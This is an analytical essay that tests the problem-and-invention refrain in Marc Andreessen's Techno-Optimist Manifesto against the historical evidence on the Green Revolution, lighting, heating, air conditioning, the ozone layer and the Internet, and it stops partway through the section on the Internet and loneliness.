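# "We had a problem of starvation, so we invented the Green Revolution": Andreessen's list of inventions and the argument against slowing AI

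## What does the passage say, and what is it meant to prove?

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, an essay the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published online on 16 October 2023, defends techno-optimism, the view that technological progress is and will remain the main source of human well-being. Seven consecutive lines near the beginning each pair a human problem with a technology. The first is "We had a problem of starvation, so we invented the Green Revolution." The Green Revolution is the spread of high-yielding varieties of wheat, rice and other crops, together with fertilizer and irrigation, through poorer countries from the 1960s. Andreessen uses the seven lines ("the refrain") as historical evidence that technology can solve any material problem. This claim supports his later argument that slowing artificial intelligence leads to deaths.

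Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, and co-founded the browser company Netscape. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, also known as a16z, which holds stakes in AI companies. He therefore stands to gain if those companies grow quickly and face few rules. This is a good reason to check his examples, but it does not make them false. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the economic value it creates, and the rest goes to society. This only partly answers the suspicion about his interests, because 2% of a very large sum is still a strong motive.

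The essay runs to about 5,200 words, mostly in paragraphs of one or two sentences, many of which begin "We believe". Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, presented it as the successor to the June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". Instead of giving footnotes, Andreessen closes with a list of "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism" and asks readers to study their work. The refrain has no dates, figures or sources, so a reader who wants to test a line has to find the evidence elsewhere. Andreessen's firm still promotes the text, and on 1 January 2026 it reposted an October 2023 podcast, Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, in which they answer listeners' questions about it.

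### The wording of the refrain

The refrain ends a short section on economic growth. Andreessen lists three sources of growth: population, natural resources and technology. He writes that populations in rich countries are shrinking and that the use of natural resources has sharp limits, so technology is the only source that can last. He then claims that there is "no material problem" that "cannot be solved with more technology", whether nature or technology created the problem. The seven pairs come immediately after this claim.

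| Problem | What "we" invented | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| Starvation | The Green Revolution | Past |
| Darkness | Electric lighting | Past |
| Cold | Indoor heating | Past |
| Heat | Air conditioning | Past |
| Isolation | The Internet | Past |
| Pandemics | Vaccines | Past |
| Poverty | "technology to create abundance" | Present |

After the pairs comes a promise. "Give us a real world problem", Andreessen writes, and "we can invent technology that will solve it."

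The last line, on poverty, is in the present tense ("We have a problem of poverty") and names no particular invention, whereas the other six are in the past tense and name something that exists. It is a forecast, so it cannot serve as evidence that technology solves problems, but its place at the end of a list of achievements makes it look better supported than it is.

The promise is also broader than the claim that introduced the list. Andreessen drops the word "material" and now includes any "real world problem." He also says that people can produce a solution on request, whereas he earlier claimed only that one is possible.

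### The argument

Andreessen does not lay the passage out as a formal argument. Put into premises and conclusions, it comes to something like this:

1. People faced starvation, darkness, cold, heat, isolation and pandemics, and in each case they invented a technology that solved the problem.
2. Those six problems are a fair sample of all material problems, including future ones and ones that technology creates.
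3. Therefore more technology can solve any material problem.
4. Poverty is a material problem.
5. Therefore more technology can solve poverty.

Andreessen doesn't state premise 2 in the text, but the argument fails without it. Six successes show that technology can solve some problems. They show that technology can solve every problem only if they are typical, and Andreessen seems to have picked them because they are successes. Someone could use the same method to draw the opposite conclusion, by listing six problems that persist despite every invention meant to solve them.

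The universal claim covers problems "created by nature or by technology", but the six past-tense problems all appear to be hardships that people faced long before modern industry. None is a clear case of one technology removing a harm that another caused. Elsewhere in the essay, Andreessen does argue that technology is the cure for environmental damage, and he offers nuclear fission as the source of nearly unlimited clean energy. But he complains that the United States did not build the plants, so this too is a solution he expects rather than one he can report. This lack of examples matters a good deal for an argument about AI, because critics of fast AI development are worried about dangers that technology would create.

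Premise 1 also holds more than it seems to. Each past-tense line combines three separate claims. In the line on darkness they are:

- Motive: the problem of darkness prompted people to invent electric lighting.
- Cause: electric lighting is what reduced the problem.
- Completion: the problem is now past, since "we had" it.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. To check the motive, a historian would look at what the inventors and their funders were trying to do. Checking the causal claim requires a comparison with what would have happened without the invention, which is hard whenever incomes, laws or public services changed in the same years. Current figures on how many people still go without show whether the problem has ended. A line can be right about one of these claims and wrong about another. For example, an invention may relieve a hardship its inventors didn't have in mind, and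 a problem can shrink a great deal without ending, as hunger has.

The argument depends mostly on the causal claim, since a technology that did not reduce a problem is no evidence that technology can solve problems. The closing promise also depends on the inventors' motives. If the great inventions were often by-products of work on something else, the record would show that technology tends to help people in the long run, but not that people can pick a problem and invent a solution to it.

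### What counts as a material problem

Andreessen never defines "material", but later in the essay he calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and adds that material abundance opens the space for religion, politics and choices about how to live. Material problems, then, are presumably those of goods and physical conditions, not of faith, power or justice. On that reading, the universal claim does not cover tyranny, war or discrimination.

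Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, spent much of the 1960s asking which problems engineers could take over from politicians. In *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) drew a more exact line between technological and social problems. He called a question technological if people could pose it in strictly technological terms and answer it entirely within natural science and engineering. Such questions are easier to work on because only a few people have to agree before work can start, and success is easy to recognize: "The H-bomb either goes off or it doesn't go off". A social problem, by contrast, exists because many people behave in ways that society finds unacceptable, and solving it means persuading many of them to change.

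Some of the problems in the refrain are at least partly social, by Weinberg's distinction between technological and social problems. Designing a vaccine is a technological problem, but ending a pandemic also requires very large numbers of people to get vaccinated. Isolation is a material problem if it means the cost of sending a message, but much less obviously so if it means loneliness. Poverty was one of Weinberg's two leading examples of a social problem, along with war.

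Because the term has no fixed meaning, the universal claim is very hard to refute. If a critic points to a famine that an army causes by blocking food shipments, a defender can reply that the problem is political and so not material. If the critic points to a disease that remains uncured after a century of research, the defender can reply that the cure will take more technology, since Andreessen sets no date by which it must arrive. These replies mean that no observation could count against the claim, so it gives little guidance about any particular case.

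A definition of "material" would fix this, but each of these two creates another difficulty. If a problem is material whenever supplying some good would remove it, regardless of why people lack the good, then the blockade famine counts, and it is a counterexample unless somebody invents a way to get food past the army. If a problem is material only when missing technical knowledge is the sole obstacle to solving it, the claim becomes close to true by definition, but it probably no longer covers poverty, or any danger from AI that depends on how companies and governments behave.

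A manifesto needn't be as careful as a treatise, and Andreessen does qualify his claims in places. He writes that "we are not Utopians" and that change happens only at the margin. Shortly before the refrain, he approvingly quotes the economist Paul Collier's remark that growth is "not a cure-all". If "solved" means "made much smaller", the passage is much easier to defend as a statement about the past, but it then falls short of the promise in its last line.

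### Earlier versions of the idea

Other writers argued for something like the universal claim long before 2023, but they attached conditions that are missing from the refrain.

The physicist David Deutsch comes closest to Andreessen's wording. In a talk at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford, Deutsch (2005) reasoned that if the laws of physics do not forbid something, only a lack of knowledge can stop people from doing it. His example was a cube of intergalactic space the size of the solar system, which is emptier than any vacuum on Earth but holds about a million tons of matter, enough for a space station full of scientists who knew how to use it. He ended with two sentences to carve in stone: "problems are inevitable" and "problems are soluble". By "soluble" he means that a solution is physically possible, not that anyone will find it. He said in the same talk that humanity may survive or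 fail to survive, depending on "whether we create the relevant knowledge in time". Andreessen's closing line is a prophecy of success, whereas *The Bright Side*, an extract from Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, describes optimism as "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success".

Deutsch is closer to Andreessen on precaution. The precautionary principle says that a possibly harmful activity may be restricted before the harm is proved. Deutsch argued in the talk that no such principle can protect people from problems they do not yet foresee, so a society needs to be able to repair damage as well as avoid it. But he acknowledged that prevention takes far less effort than cure when people know what to prevent, which leaves room for considerable caution about dangers already identified.

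In his 1996 article *Resources and Population*, the economist Julian Simon explained how shortages lead to inventions, the link that "so" implies in "so we invented". Growing populations and incomes raise demand, which raises prices. High prices send people looking for new supplies and substitutes. Most of them fail, but some succeed, and their discoveries leave everyone better off than if the shortage had never happened. Simon backed this account with long-run price records and a standing offer to bet on the trends. In the conclusion to a revised edition of *The Ultimate Resource*, first published in 1981, he called people the ultimate resource and wrote that "we need our problems". He also acknowledged that resources are scarce in the short run, that the process depends on economic liberty and secure property, and that "war or some new pollution may do us all in". Because his mechanism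 works through prices, it applies best to goods like copper or wheat. A danger that nobody pays for in advance produces no price rise to prompt a search for solutions.

Weinberg came closest to the refrain in method, since he also worked from a list of problems and inventions. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) credits him with coining the term "technological fix" in 1965. It meant using an invention to get around a social problem without first changing people's attitudes. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), Weinberg credited mass production with making poverty "relatively tractable" and the hydrogen bomb with deterring large-scale war. He also listed cheap fresh water from nuclear-powered desalination and the intrauterine device, which requires one decision where the contraceptive pill requires one every day. Half in jest, he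 suggested free air conditioners for every Black family in Watts, the Los Angeles district that had seen riots in 1965, on the theory that hot weather brings on rioting.

Weinberg was enthusiastic about technological fixes, but he reached a more modest conclusion than Andreessen. He wrote that such fixes tend to be incomplete and unstable, and "to replace one social problem with another". His best example was the peace that rested on the hydrogen bomb. He conceded to his critics that "Technology will never replace social engineering" and claimed only that it widens a society's options and gives it more time.

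Andreessen names two of these three writers. He quotes Simon on the ultimate resource and Deutsch on the "duty to be optimistic" (a phrase Deutsch credits to the philosopher Karl Popper), and lists both among his patron saints. He doesn't mention Weinberg. The passage does resemble Weinberg's work, but nothing in the essay shows that Andreessen had read him.

### Accelerationists, "decels" and existential risk

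The first two names on the list of patron saints, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, are online pseudonyms. Both belong to early promoters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology, above all AI, developed as fast as possible. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces the movement's announcement to a May 2022 tweet by Beff Jezos, whom journalists later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. An early statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, treats capitalism as a form of intelligence that adapts best when nobody steers it from above, and warns that heavy regulation slows the advance of civilization. It also professes no particular loyalty to biological life. Andreessen shares the economics but keeps humans at the centre, calling the combination of markets and technology perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is". He declares a belief in "accelerationism"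 without using the name e/acc.

Accelerationists call their opponents "decels", short for "decelerationists", as an insult. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) defines the term neutrally as someone who thinks that AI and other new technologies are developing so fast that they are likely to cause very serious problems, and that people should deliberately slow them down. The dictionary's example comes from a November 2023 news report on people who had signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI research. The reporter noted that they still wanted new AI and only wished to be more careful about it. Andreessen doesn't use "decel" in the manifesto, but he uses "deceleration" once about AI and once in a list of enemies, alongside "de-growth" and "depopulation". The list groups people who want one technology tested for longer with people who want a smaller economy and a smaller population.

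Many people want to slow AI because of existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity goes extinct or its future is permanently ruined. Andreessen puts the phrase in quotation marks and lists it first among a dozen names for what he calls a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology. He does not discuss it as a possible exception to the universal claim, although it is the most obvious candidate. Extinction would leave nobody to invent a remedy, whereas in each of the six past-tense lines people lived with the problem, often for thousands of years, and enough of them survived to work on it.

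## Did the Green Revolution end starvation?

The Green Revolution greatly increased harvests in many poor countries and probably saved a large number of lives, but it did not end starvation. About 645 million people went hungry in 2025. Andreessen's line on starvation, like the others in his refrain, implies that the problem prompted the invention, that the invention reduced the problem, and that the problem is now solved. The historical record supports the first two claims fairly well, with reservations about India, and contradicts the third.

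### How it worked

Fertilizer supplies the nitrogen that grain crops need, but when farmers gave traditional wheat or rice a heavy dose, the tall plants tended to topple under the weight of their own grain. Breeders call this lodging. In Mexico, it began to limit wheat yields at about 4.5 tons per hectare. Norman Borlaug, the American plant breeder who led wheat research there, looked for a shorter plant and found Norin 10, an extremely short wheat from Japan. In 1954 his team began crossing it with Mexican varieties. The new "semi-dwarf" wheats put more of their energy into grain and less into stalks and leaves, and their stiff stems held the extra weight. In his Nobel Peace Prize lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity*, Borlaug (1970) reported that the potential yield under ideal conditions doubled to nine tons per hectare.

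His team also grew two generations a year, one near sea level in northern Mexico and one at 2,500 metres near Toluca, far to the south. Only plants that could cope with different day lengths and diseases did well in both places, so the seed later grew well in India and Pakistan. Breeders in the Philippines produced short-stemmed rice in the 1960s.

Farmers needed much more than the new seeds. Borlaug called the new varieties the catalyst of the Green Revolution and chemical fertilizer its fuel. Each kilogram of nitrogen added 20 to 25 kilograms of grain with the new wheat, compared with 10 with the old. In *New Histories of the Indian Green Revolution* (2019), the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone, the best-known recent critic of the standard story, cites research showing that Borlaug's main varieties beat tall Indian wheats only when farmers applied at least 80 kilograms of fertilizer per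 hectare. The crops also needed reliable water, which many Indian farmers got by sinking tube wells (narrow, deep wells with a pump). To pay for all this, farmers needed credit and some assurance that a big harvest would not make prices collapse.

### Who paid for it

The Mexican research began in 1943 as a joint project of the Mexican agriculture ministry and the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity. In 1960 the Rockefeller and Ford Foundations and the Philippine government set up the International Rice Research Institute. A similar centre for maize and wheat followed in Mexico, and government aid agencies later helped fund the network. The institutes gave their varieties away, and farmers could save seed and share it with neighbours.

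The funders wanted to prevent hunger and also hoped that better-fed peasants would be less likely to turn to communism. William Gaud, the American aid official who coined the name "Green Revolution", contrasted it with the "Red Revolution" of the Soviets.

According to Shah, Vijayshankar and Harris (2021) in *Water and Agricultural Transformation in India*, the Indian government set up a corporation in 1965 to buy grain at guaranteed minimum prices, and nationalised 14 banks in 1969. Before the banks were nationalised, commercial banks served fewer than 1% of Indian villages. Shah and his co-authors argue that the Green Revolution would not have taken off in a free market, because a bumper crop would have pushed prices down and left farmers worse off.

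The Green Revolution is good evidence for what technology can do, but poor evidence for Andreessen's claim in the manifesto that free markets are the most effective way to organise a technological economy. A company has little reason to spend years breeding a crop for poor farmers who can replant the seed without paying again. Markets did play a part, since farmers paid for many of the wells and private firms sold them machinery and fertilizer. The Mackinac Center, an American free-market think tank, stresses that the money came almost entirely from developing countries and private charities, not from the governments of rich countries. That understates the role of aid agencies, and a charity that gives seed away isn't selling it on a market.

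### The evidence for a large effect

Weather, prices and government policy also changed after 1965, so comparing harvests before and after that year cannot isolate the effect of the seeds. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) avoids much of this problem by using differences in when new varieties of each crop arrived. Research institutes released high-yielding wheat in 1965 and rice and maize in 1966, but sorghum only in 1983 and cassava in 1984. Breeders made no serious effort on nine minor crops, including quinoa, buckwheat and taro.

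The three economists first compared the yields of different crops within the same country and year, across 90 developing countries from 1945 to 2010. A drought or a new road affects many crops at once, so if rice and taro yields move together until 1966 and rice yields then grow faster, the new rice is the likely reason. Ten years after the release of a crop's first new variety, the crop's yields were on average 9% higher than if they had kept pace with crops that had no new varieties. After forty years, they were 75% higher.

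They then estimated how much each country stood to gain, given what its farmers grew in the early 1960s:

*predicted gain = sum over all crops of (the crop's share of output before 1965 × the gain from its new varieties)*

In an invented example, rice makes up 60% of a country's food output and millet 40%, and new varieties raise rice yields by 60% and millet yields by 10%. The predicted gain is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10%, or 40%. With real data, the figure for the average country was 44% by 2010. Later changes in policy or income cannot have influenced the crop shares, which date from before the new seeds arrived.

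Countries with larger predicted gains did later become richer. Those that specialised in wheat, rice and maize grew about as fast as the others before 1965, and began to grow faster roughly ten years later. Gollin and colleagues calculate that a ten-year delay to the Green Revolution would have left GDP per person in the developing world 17% lower in 2010. They estimate that without any Green Revolution it would have been about half its actual level, but they trust this figure less because it assumes that no other source of growth would have appeared. Even the ten-year estimate has considerable statistical uncertainty, and it leaves out environmental damage and effects on world food prices.

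The same delay would have added 223 million people to the developing world by 2010, because it would have increased births even more than deaths. The new crops' higher yields lowered mortality among adults and especially among infants, but families also had fewer children, perhaps because parents with higher incomes chose to invest more in each child. The mortality figures cover all causes, so they do not show how many people the seeds saved from starvation, but they do suggest that the number was well above zero.

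### The argument about India

In the standard story, India's population had outgrown its food supply by the mid-1960s, and Borlaug's wheat arrived just in time to prevent mass famine. Stone, summarising the work of several historians, argues that the crisis was a two-year drought that began in 1965, after the government had neglected farming. The government had put heavy industry first, accepted cheap American wheat that undercut Indian growers, and encouraged farmers to switch from rice to export crops such as jute. When the rains returned in 1967, nearly every crop did well, including cotton and tea.

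Nobody disputes that India's wheat production boomed. Borlaug's figures show it rising from 12.3 million tons in 1964–65, a record harvest before the drought, to 20 million in 1970. Stone objects that wheat grew at the expense of other crops. He takes his growth rates from a 2015 doctoral thesis by Kapil Subramanian, who compared the years before the drought with the Green Revolution years so that recovery from the drought would not count as progress. Annual growth in total food-grain production fell from 2.8% to 1.9%, and in rice from 3.5% to 1.9%. Pulses (beans, lentils and similar crops) are an important source of protein, and their yields went from rising by 1.2% a year to falling. Indian planning figures quoted by the writer Bharat Dogra also show a slowdown in rice, though a milder one, with growth in yields per hectare falling from 3.2% a year before 1968 to 2.7% over the following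 twelve years.

These numbers are better evidence that growth failed to speed up than that it slowed down. Stone's graph shows food-grain output rising along a nearly straight line from 1950 to 2000. When output grows by the same amount each year, the percentage growth rate falls, because an extra two million tons is 4% of 50 million but 2% of 100 million. Some of Stone's supporters also claim more than he does. Todhunter's *Myths About the Green Revolution* credits him with finding that food output per person stayed flat or fell, but Stone describes a steady rise.

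In a 2023 article for The India Forum, *The Green Revolution is a Warning, not a Blueprint*, Stone doubted that the Green Revolution produced any more food than India would have grown anyway. An unchanged trend in food production does not prove this. Shah and colleagues accept much of the revisionist history, including that fears of mass starvation were exaggerated, but they point out that India ran out of new farmland. The cultivated area grew from 123 million hectares in the early 1950s to 136 million in the early 1960s, reached about 140 million in the early 1970s and has hardly changed since. Part of the earlier growth in production had come from ploughing new fields. Once that stopped, farmers could keep production growing at the same rate only by getting more from each field, through higher yields or extra harvests.

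The seeds' share of the credit is harder to determine. Subramanian gives most of the credit to tube wells, and farmers took up the new wheat mainly where they had wells. But a well was also worth more to a farmer whose crop could make full use of the water, so dividing the credit may not make much sense.

Stone disagrees with Gollin and his co-authors partly because they measure different things. Stone follows one country's output before and after the seeds arrived, while the economists compare many countries to estimate what would have happened without them. Stone's history shows a weakness in their comparison of crops. If a government guarantees a high price for wheat, and farmers move their best land and fertilizer from lentils to wheat, wheat yields will rise relative to other crops' yields without an equal gain in total food. The comparison of countries answers much of this objection,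 since average yields across all food crops rose more in the countries with larger predicted gains. Stone makes a good case against the story that a new kind of wheat rescued a nation at the last minute, but he offers much less against a large effect across dozens of countries over 45 years.

### Side effects, and Africa

The new crops made farmers depend on purchased inputs. According to Stone's India Forum article, Indian farmers used 8 kilograms of fertilizer per ton of food in 1965 and 44 kilograms in 1980. Extra fertilizer also adds less grain than it once did. Shah and his co-authors cite a fall from about 25 kilograms of grain per kilogram of fertilizer in the 1960s to 6 by 2010. India now pumps more groundwater than China and the United States combined, and at least 60% of its districts have overused or badly contaminated supplies. Gollin and his co-authors found, however, that higher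 yields reduced the amount of land farmers needed. India's groundwater problem remains unsolved after half a century, although Andreessen says that technology can also solve the problems it creates.

Africa benefited later and less. Many African farmers grow cassava, sorghum and millet, which scientists in rich countries had largely ignored, so breeders had to start almost from scratch. Improved varieties of these crops came nearly twenty years after the new wheat and rice, and they raised sorghum and millet yields only modestly. Irrigation also mattered, and Borlaug acknowledged in 1970 that most of the gains so far had been on irrigated land. But progress in Africa has continued, and scattered evidence suggests that adoption of improved varieties rose as much in the 2000s as in the previous four decades.

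### "A billion lives"

Admirers often credit Borlaug with saving a billion lives. The figure seems to come from famine forecasts rather than a count of deaths. Avery (2009), in *Borlaug*, recalls that after the Second World War experts predicted that a billion people would soon starve in Asia. The Washington Times (2009) sets the billion-lives claim beside a forecast from the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* that at least 10 million people would starve to death in each year of the 1970s. The reasoning appears to be that Borlaug must have prevented the predicted deaths because they did not happen. This assumes that the predictions would otherwise have come true, and even Ehrlich's minimum adds up to only 100 million over the decade. Econlib (2014) calls the billion an exaggeration and notes that India's whole population in 1971 was 548 million.

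The Green Revolution probably saved many lives, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many. Stone goes too far when he puts the number at zero. In *Historians rethink the Green Revolution* (2019), a blog post reprinted by the campaign group GMWatch, he asks who would have starved after the rains returned if there was no real famine even during the drought. But the United States shipped 10 million tons of wheat to India in 1965–66 alone, so the drought years do not show how Indians would have managed without help. Long-term undernourishment also kills people, especially children, even when there is no famine.

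Borlaug was more modest about the Green Revolution than his admirers. In his Nobel lecture he called it "a temporary success in man's war against hunger" that had given humanity "a breathing space" of perhaps three decades. He thought the term "green revolution" was premature because only wheat, rice and maize had gained much. In his acceptance speech the day before, he said there could be no permanent progress against hunger unless food producers and advocates of population control worked together. He may have been too pessimistic about this if higher yields themselves lead to fewer births.

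### Hunger without a shortage of food

Borlaug also saw that growing enough food would not by itself end hunger. He estimated that a 30% increase in the developing world's cereal production could in theory eliminate hunger there, but that people with "little or no purchasing power" would still go hungry.

The economist Amartya Sen developed this point in *Poverty and Famines* (1981), arguing that people starve when they lose the means to grow, buy or receive food, and that this can happen even when the total supply stays about the same. His main example was the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed around three million people. He estimated that the food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had raised the price of rice far beyond what rural labourers could afford. Other scholars dispute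 his supply figures for Bengal, but his general argument is widely accepted. The same problem can also cause chronic hunger, as in India. Government grain stocks there approached 100 million tons in July 2020, yet Shah and his co-authors cite an estimate of 189 million undernourished Indians in 2017–19.

Sen attributed the end of India's great famines to democracy, arguing that an elected government that faces opposition parties and a free press cannot easily ignore starvation. India became independent in 1947, nearly twenty years before Borlaug's wheat arrived.

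Hunger has nevertheless fallen a lot since the 1960s. In 1970 Borlaug said that half of the world's population was undernourished. UN News (2026) puts the share in 2025 at 7.8%, or 645 million people, down from 8.6% in 2022. A UN briefing gave an uncertainty range of 608 to 696 million for 2025. The 1970 and 2025 figures are only roughly comparable because the methods differ, but the fall is too large for a change of method to explain. About 309 million of the hungry live in Africa, which for the first time has more hungry people than any other region.

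The worst hunger today occurs mostly alongside war. In 2025 the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, the international system for grading food crises, identified famine in Gaza Governorate and parts of Sudan, according to NE Herald's *Pakistan among world's top 10 hunger hotspots as acute food crisis deepens*. In 2024 an estimated 1.9 million people faced catastrophic hunger, the level at which people starve to death. SDG2 Advocacy Hub's *Global Food Crises Report 2025* (2025) places most of them in Palestine, Sudan, South Sudan, Haiti and Mali. Better wheat does little for people when fighting has cut them off from food. If Andreessen's defenders set such famines aside as political, his line about starvation covers only the starvation that poor harvests cause.

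## Did the other inventions on the list solve their problems?

Most of the other inventions greatly reduced the problems Andreessen pairs them with, but none of those problems has been eliminated. The Internet is the hardest case to judge, because it lets people communicate easily over long distances but has not clearly made them less lonely.

| Problem and invention | Did the problem prompt the invention? | Did the invention reduce the problem? | Is the problem over? |
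|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness: electric lighting | Largely | Yes, enormously | No |
| Cold: indoor heating | Yes, in prehistory | Yes | No |
| Heat: air conditioning | No, the problem was damp paper | Yes, with strong American evidence | No |
| Isolation: the Internet | Only in small part | Yes for distance, unclear for loneliness | No |
| Pandemics: vaccines | Yes | Yes, with public campaigns | No, though smallpox is gone |
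| Poverty: "technology to create abundance" | Andreessen names no invention | Yes, together with other causes | No |

### Lighting and heating

Before electricity, people lit their homes with wood fires, oil lamps and candles, and later with gas and kerosene. In the 1990s William Nordhaus, the economist whose 2% figure Andreessen cites, burned wood and sesame oil beside a light meter to work out how the price of light had changed. According to a programme on the American public radio station WFDD that used his research, a day's work bought ten minutes of light in ancient Babylon, five hours with a kerosene lamp and about 20,000 hours in the 1990s. That is a thirtyfold increase from Babylon to the kerosene lamp, followed by a further increase of about 4,000-fold in the electric age, partly because wages also rose.

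Cheap bulbs were no use in houses without power lines, and in 1935 only about 11% of American farms had electricity, although engineers had known for twenty years how to carry power far enough to reach most of them. According to the Rural Electrification Administration's *Rural Lines—USA*, power companies doubted that the lines would pay and usually charged farmers $2,000 to $3,000 a mile to build them. An industry committee called rural electrification "a social rather than an economic problem", which is close to Weinberg's distinction. Farmers' cooperatives then built their own lines with federal loans, and more than 90% of farms had electricity by the 1950s (USDA 2026). Both accounts come from the government that ran the programme. Rising farm incomes would have brought some of those lines anyway, though probably later.

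The same obstacle remains in poorer countries. The World Bank (2026) reports that 655 million people had no electricity in 2024, more than 560 million of them in Sub-Saharan Africa. Many households near a power line still cannot afford the connection fee or the wiring.

People have heated their shelters with fire for hundreds of thousands of years. Stoves, chimneys and central heating made this safer and more effective, but cold still kills more people than heat. *Global, regional, and national burden of mortality associated with non-optimal ambient temperatures* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2021) attributed about 4.6 million deaths a year to cold and about 490,000 to heat. Many of the cold deaths come from heart and lung disease on days that are only moderately cold, so better heating would prevent only some of them.

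### Air conditioning

In 1902 a printing company in Brooklyn had trouble lining up its colours, because its printers applied one ink at a time and the paper swelled and shrank with the moisture in the air. Willis Carrier, a 25-year-old engineer, designed a system that blew air over cold coils to condense the water out of it and kept the plant at 55% humidity all year. *The Invention That Changed the World*, a history by the company that bears Carrier's name, calls this the first modern air conditioning. Engineers could already heat, cool and humidify air, as the history acknowledges, but precise control of humidity was new.

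Andreessen therefore names the wrong problem, although some earlier inventors were trying to relieve heat. In the 1840s John Gorrie, a doctor in Florida, built an ice-making machine to cool feverish patients. The Brooklyn story does fit Andreessen's closing promise, because a customer brought an engineer a practical problem and had equipment to solve it within months.

The evidence that air conditioning saves lives is strong. *Adapting to Climate Change* (Barreca, Clay and colleagues, 2016) compares monthly deaths in each American state with daily temperatures from 1900 to 2004. It focuses on departures from the normal pattern, such as an unusually hot July in Illinois, because other causes of death are unlikely to change with them. The number of extra deaths caused by a day averaging above 80°F (27°C) fell by about 75% by the end of the twentieth century, and nearly all of the decline came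 after 1960. As a result, about 20,000 fewer Americans died each year than if heat had remained as deadly.

The economists then asked whether the decline was larger where more homes had air conditioning or electricity, or where people had more access to doctors. Home air conditioning accounted for essentially all of the decline, and the other two showed no clear effect. Air conditioning did not spread across states at random, so something else that spread with it could in principle have caused the decline. But air conditioning made no difference to deaths on cooler days, or to deaths from causes unrelated to heat, such as car crashes. It helped most among people over 65, whom heat is most likely to kill. Another cause would have to fit this whole pattern, which seems unlikely.

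Deaths from cold fell much less over the same century, so the American record supports Andreessen's claim about heat better than his claim about cold. Most people in very hot places still have no air conditioning. In an earlier version of their paper, Barreca and colleagues called air conditioning the most promising technology for protecting these people, and warned that its spread would speed up climate change because fossil fuels were the cheapest source of power.

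### The ozone layer

Air conditioning also tests Andreessen's claim that technology can solve the problems it creates. Early refrigerators ran on chemicals such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked. In the late 1920s, chemists at General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as a safe replacement. CFCs are neither flammable nor very poisonous, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans.

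In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer shields living things from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. It first required countries to cut CFC production and use by half, and later amendments banned both.

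The treaty is working. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. A 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica and by 2040 over most of the world. ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) put the hole's greatest extent at 10.5 million square miles, but NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, attributes the hole's size to the weather and says that long-term recovery is still on track.

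This success partly supports Andreessen's argument. Chemists found substitutes for CFCs, and few governments would have agreed to a ban that threatened refrigeration if those substitutes hadn't existed. But the substitutes would probably not have replaced CFCs fast enough on their own. The harm was spread across everyone, so a buyer who paid extra for an ozone-safe refrigerator would have received almost none of the benefit. Julian Simon's price mechanism doesn't work for a problem like this until a law gives companies a reason to switch.

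Many of the substitutes were hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but trap heat. Governments agreed to reduce HFCs too in the 2016 Kigali Amendment. Carbon News reports that 164 parties have ratified it and it should avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century. Ammonia, CFCs and HFCs each caused a new problem, as Weinberg said technological fixes tend to do, but each replacement was an improvement in some way. The ozone case is good evidence that people can repair damage done by technology, but they did it by restricting one technology while they developed another.

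### The Internet

The Internet grew out of the ARPANET, a network that ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded and first switched on in 1969. Computers were scarce and expensive, so the agency wanted researchers at one site to be able to use a machine at another. Email was added later. But some of the founders hoped for more than shared computers. In *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968), J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who each directed ARPA's computing office, predicted that people online would be happier because they could choose companions who shared their interests rather than those who lived nearby.

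The economist John Quiggin points out that until the mid-1990s, government-funded organizations produced the Internet and the World Wide Web, and academics and other users developed them without a profit motive. Andreessen co-wrote the Mosaic browser at a publicly funded computing centre at the University of Illinois. Private companies later did much to bring the Internet to homes and phones. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimates that about 6 billion people were online in 2025 and 2.2 billion were not.

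The Internet has relieved isolation for most of the world, if isolation means being out of reach. A migrant worker can now video call family on another continent for almost nothing. The Internet's effect on loneliness is much less certain.

The first well-known study, *Internet Paradox* (1998) by Robert Kraut and colleagues, followed 169 people in Pittsburgh during their first year or two online. Those who used the Internet more tended to talk less with their families and became slightly lonelier and more depressed. The study had no comparison group of people without the Internet. According to the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci in *The Social Internet* (2013), the New York Times put the finding on its front page but didn't give the same prominence to the researchers' later report that the harm had faded. Their follow-up also found that, in a new group of users, outgoing people tended to benefit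 while introverts became lonelier.

Tufekci argues that Internet users are, if anything, less isolated than other people, and that television, long commutes and long working hours are better explanations for any loss of company. Much of the research she had to work with compares people who chose to go online with people who didn't, and it predates today's heavy use of social media on phones. Experiments that assign people to use the Internet more or less can separate its effects from those of personality or income, but their results conflict:

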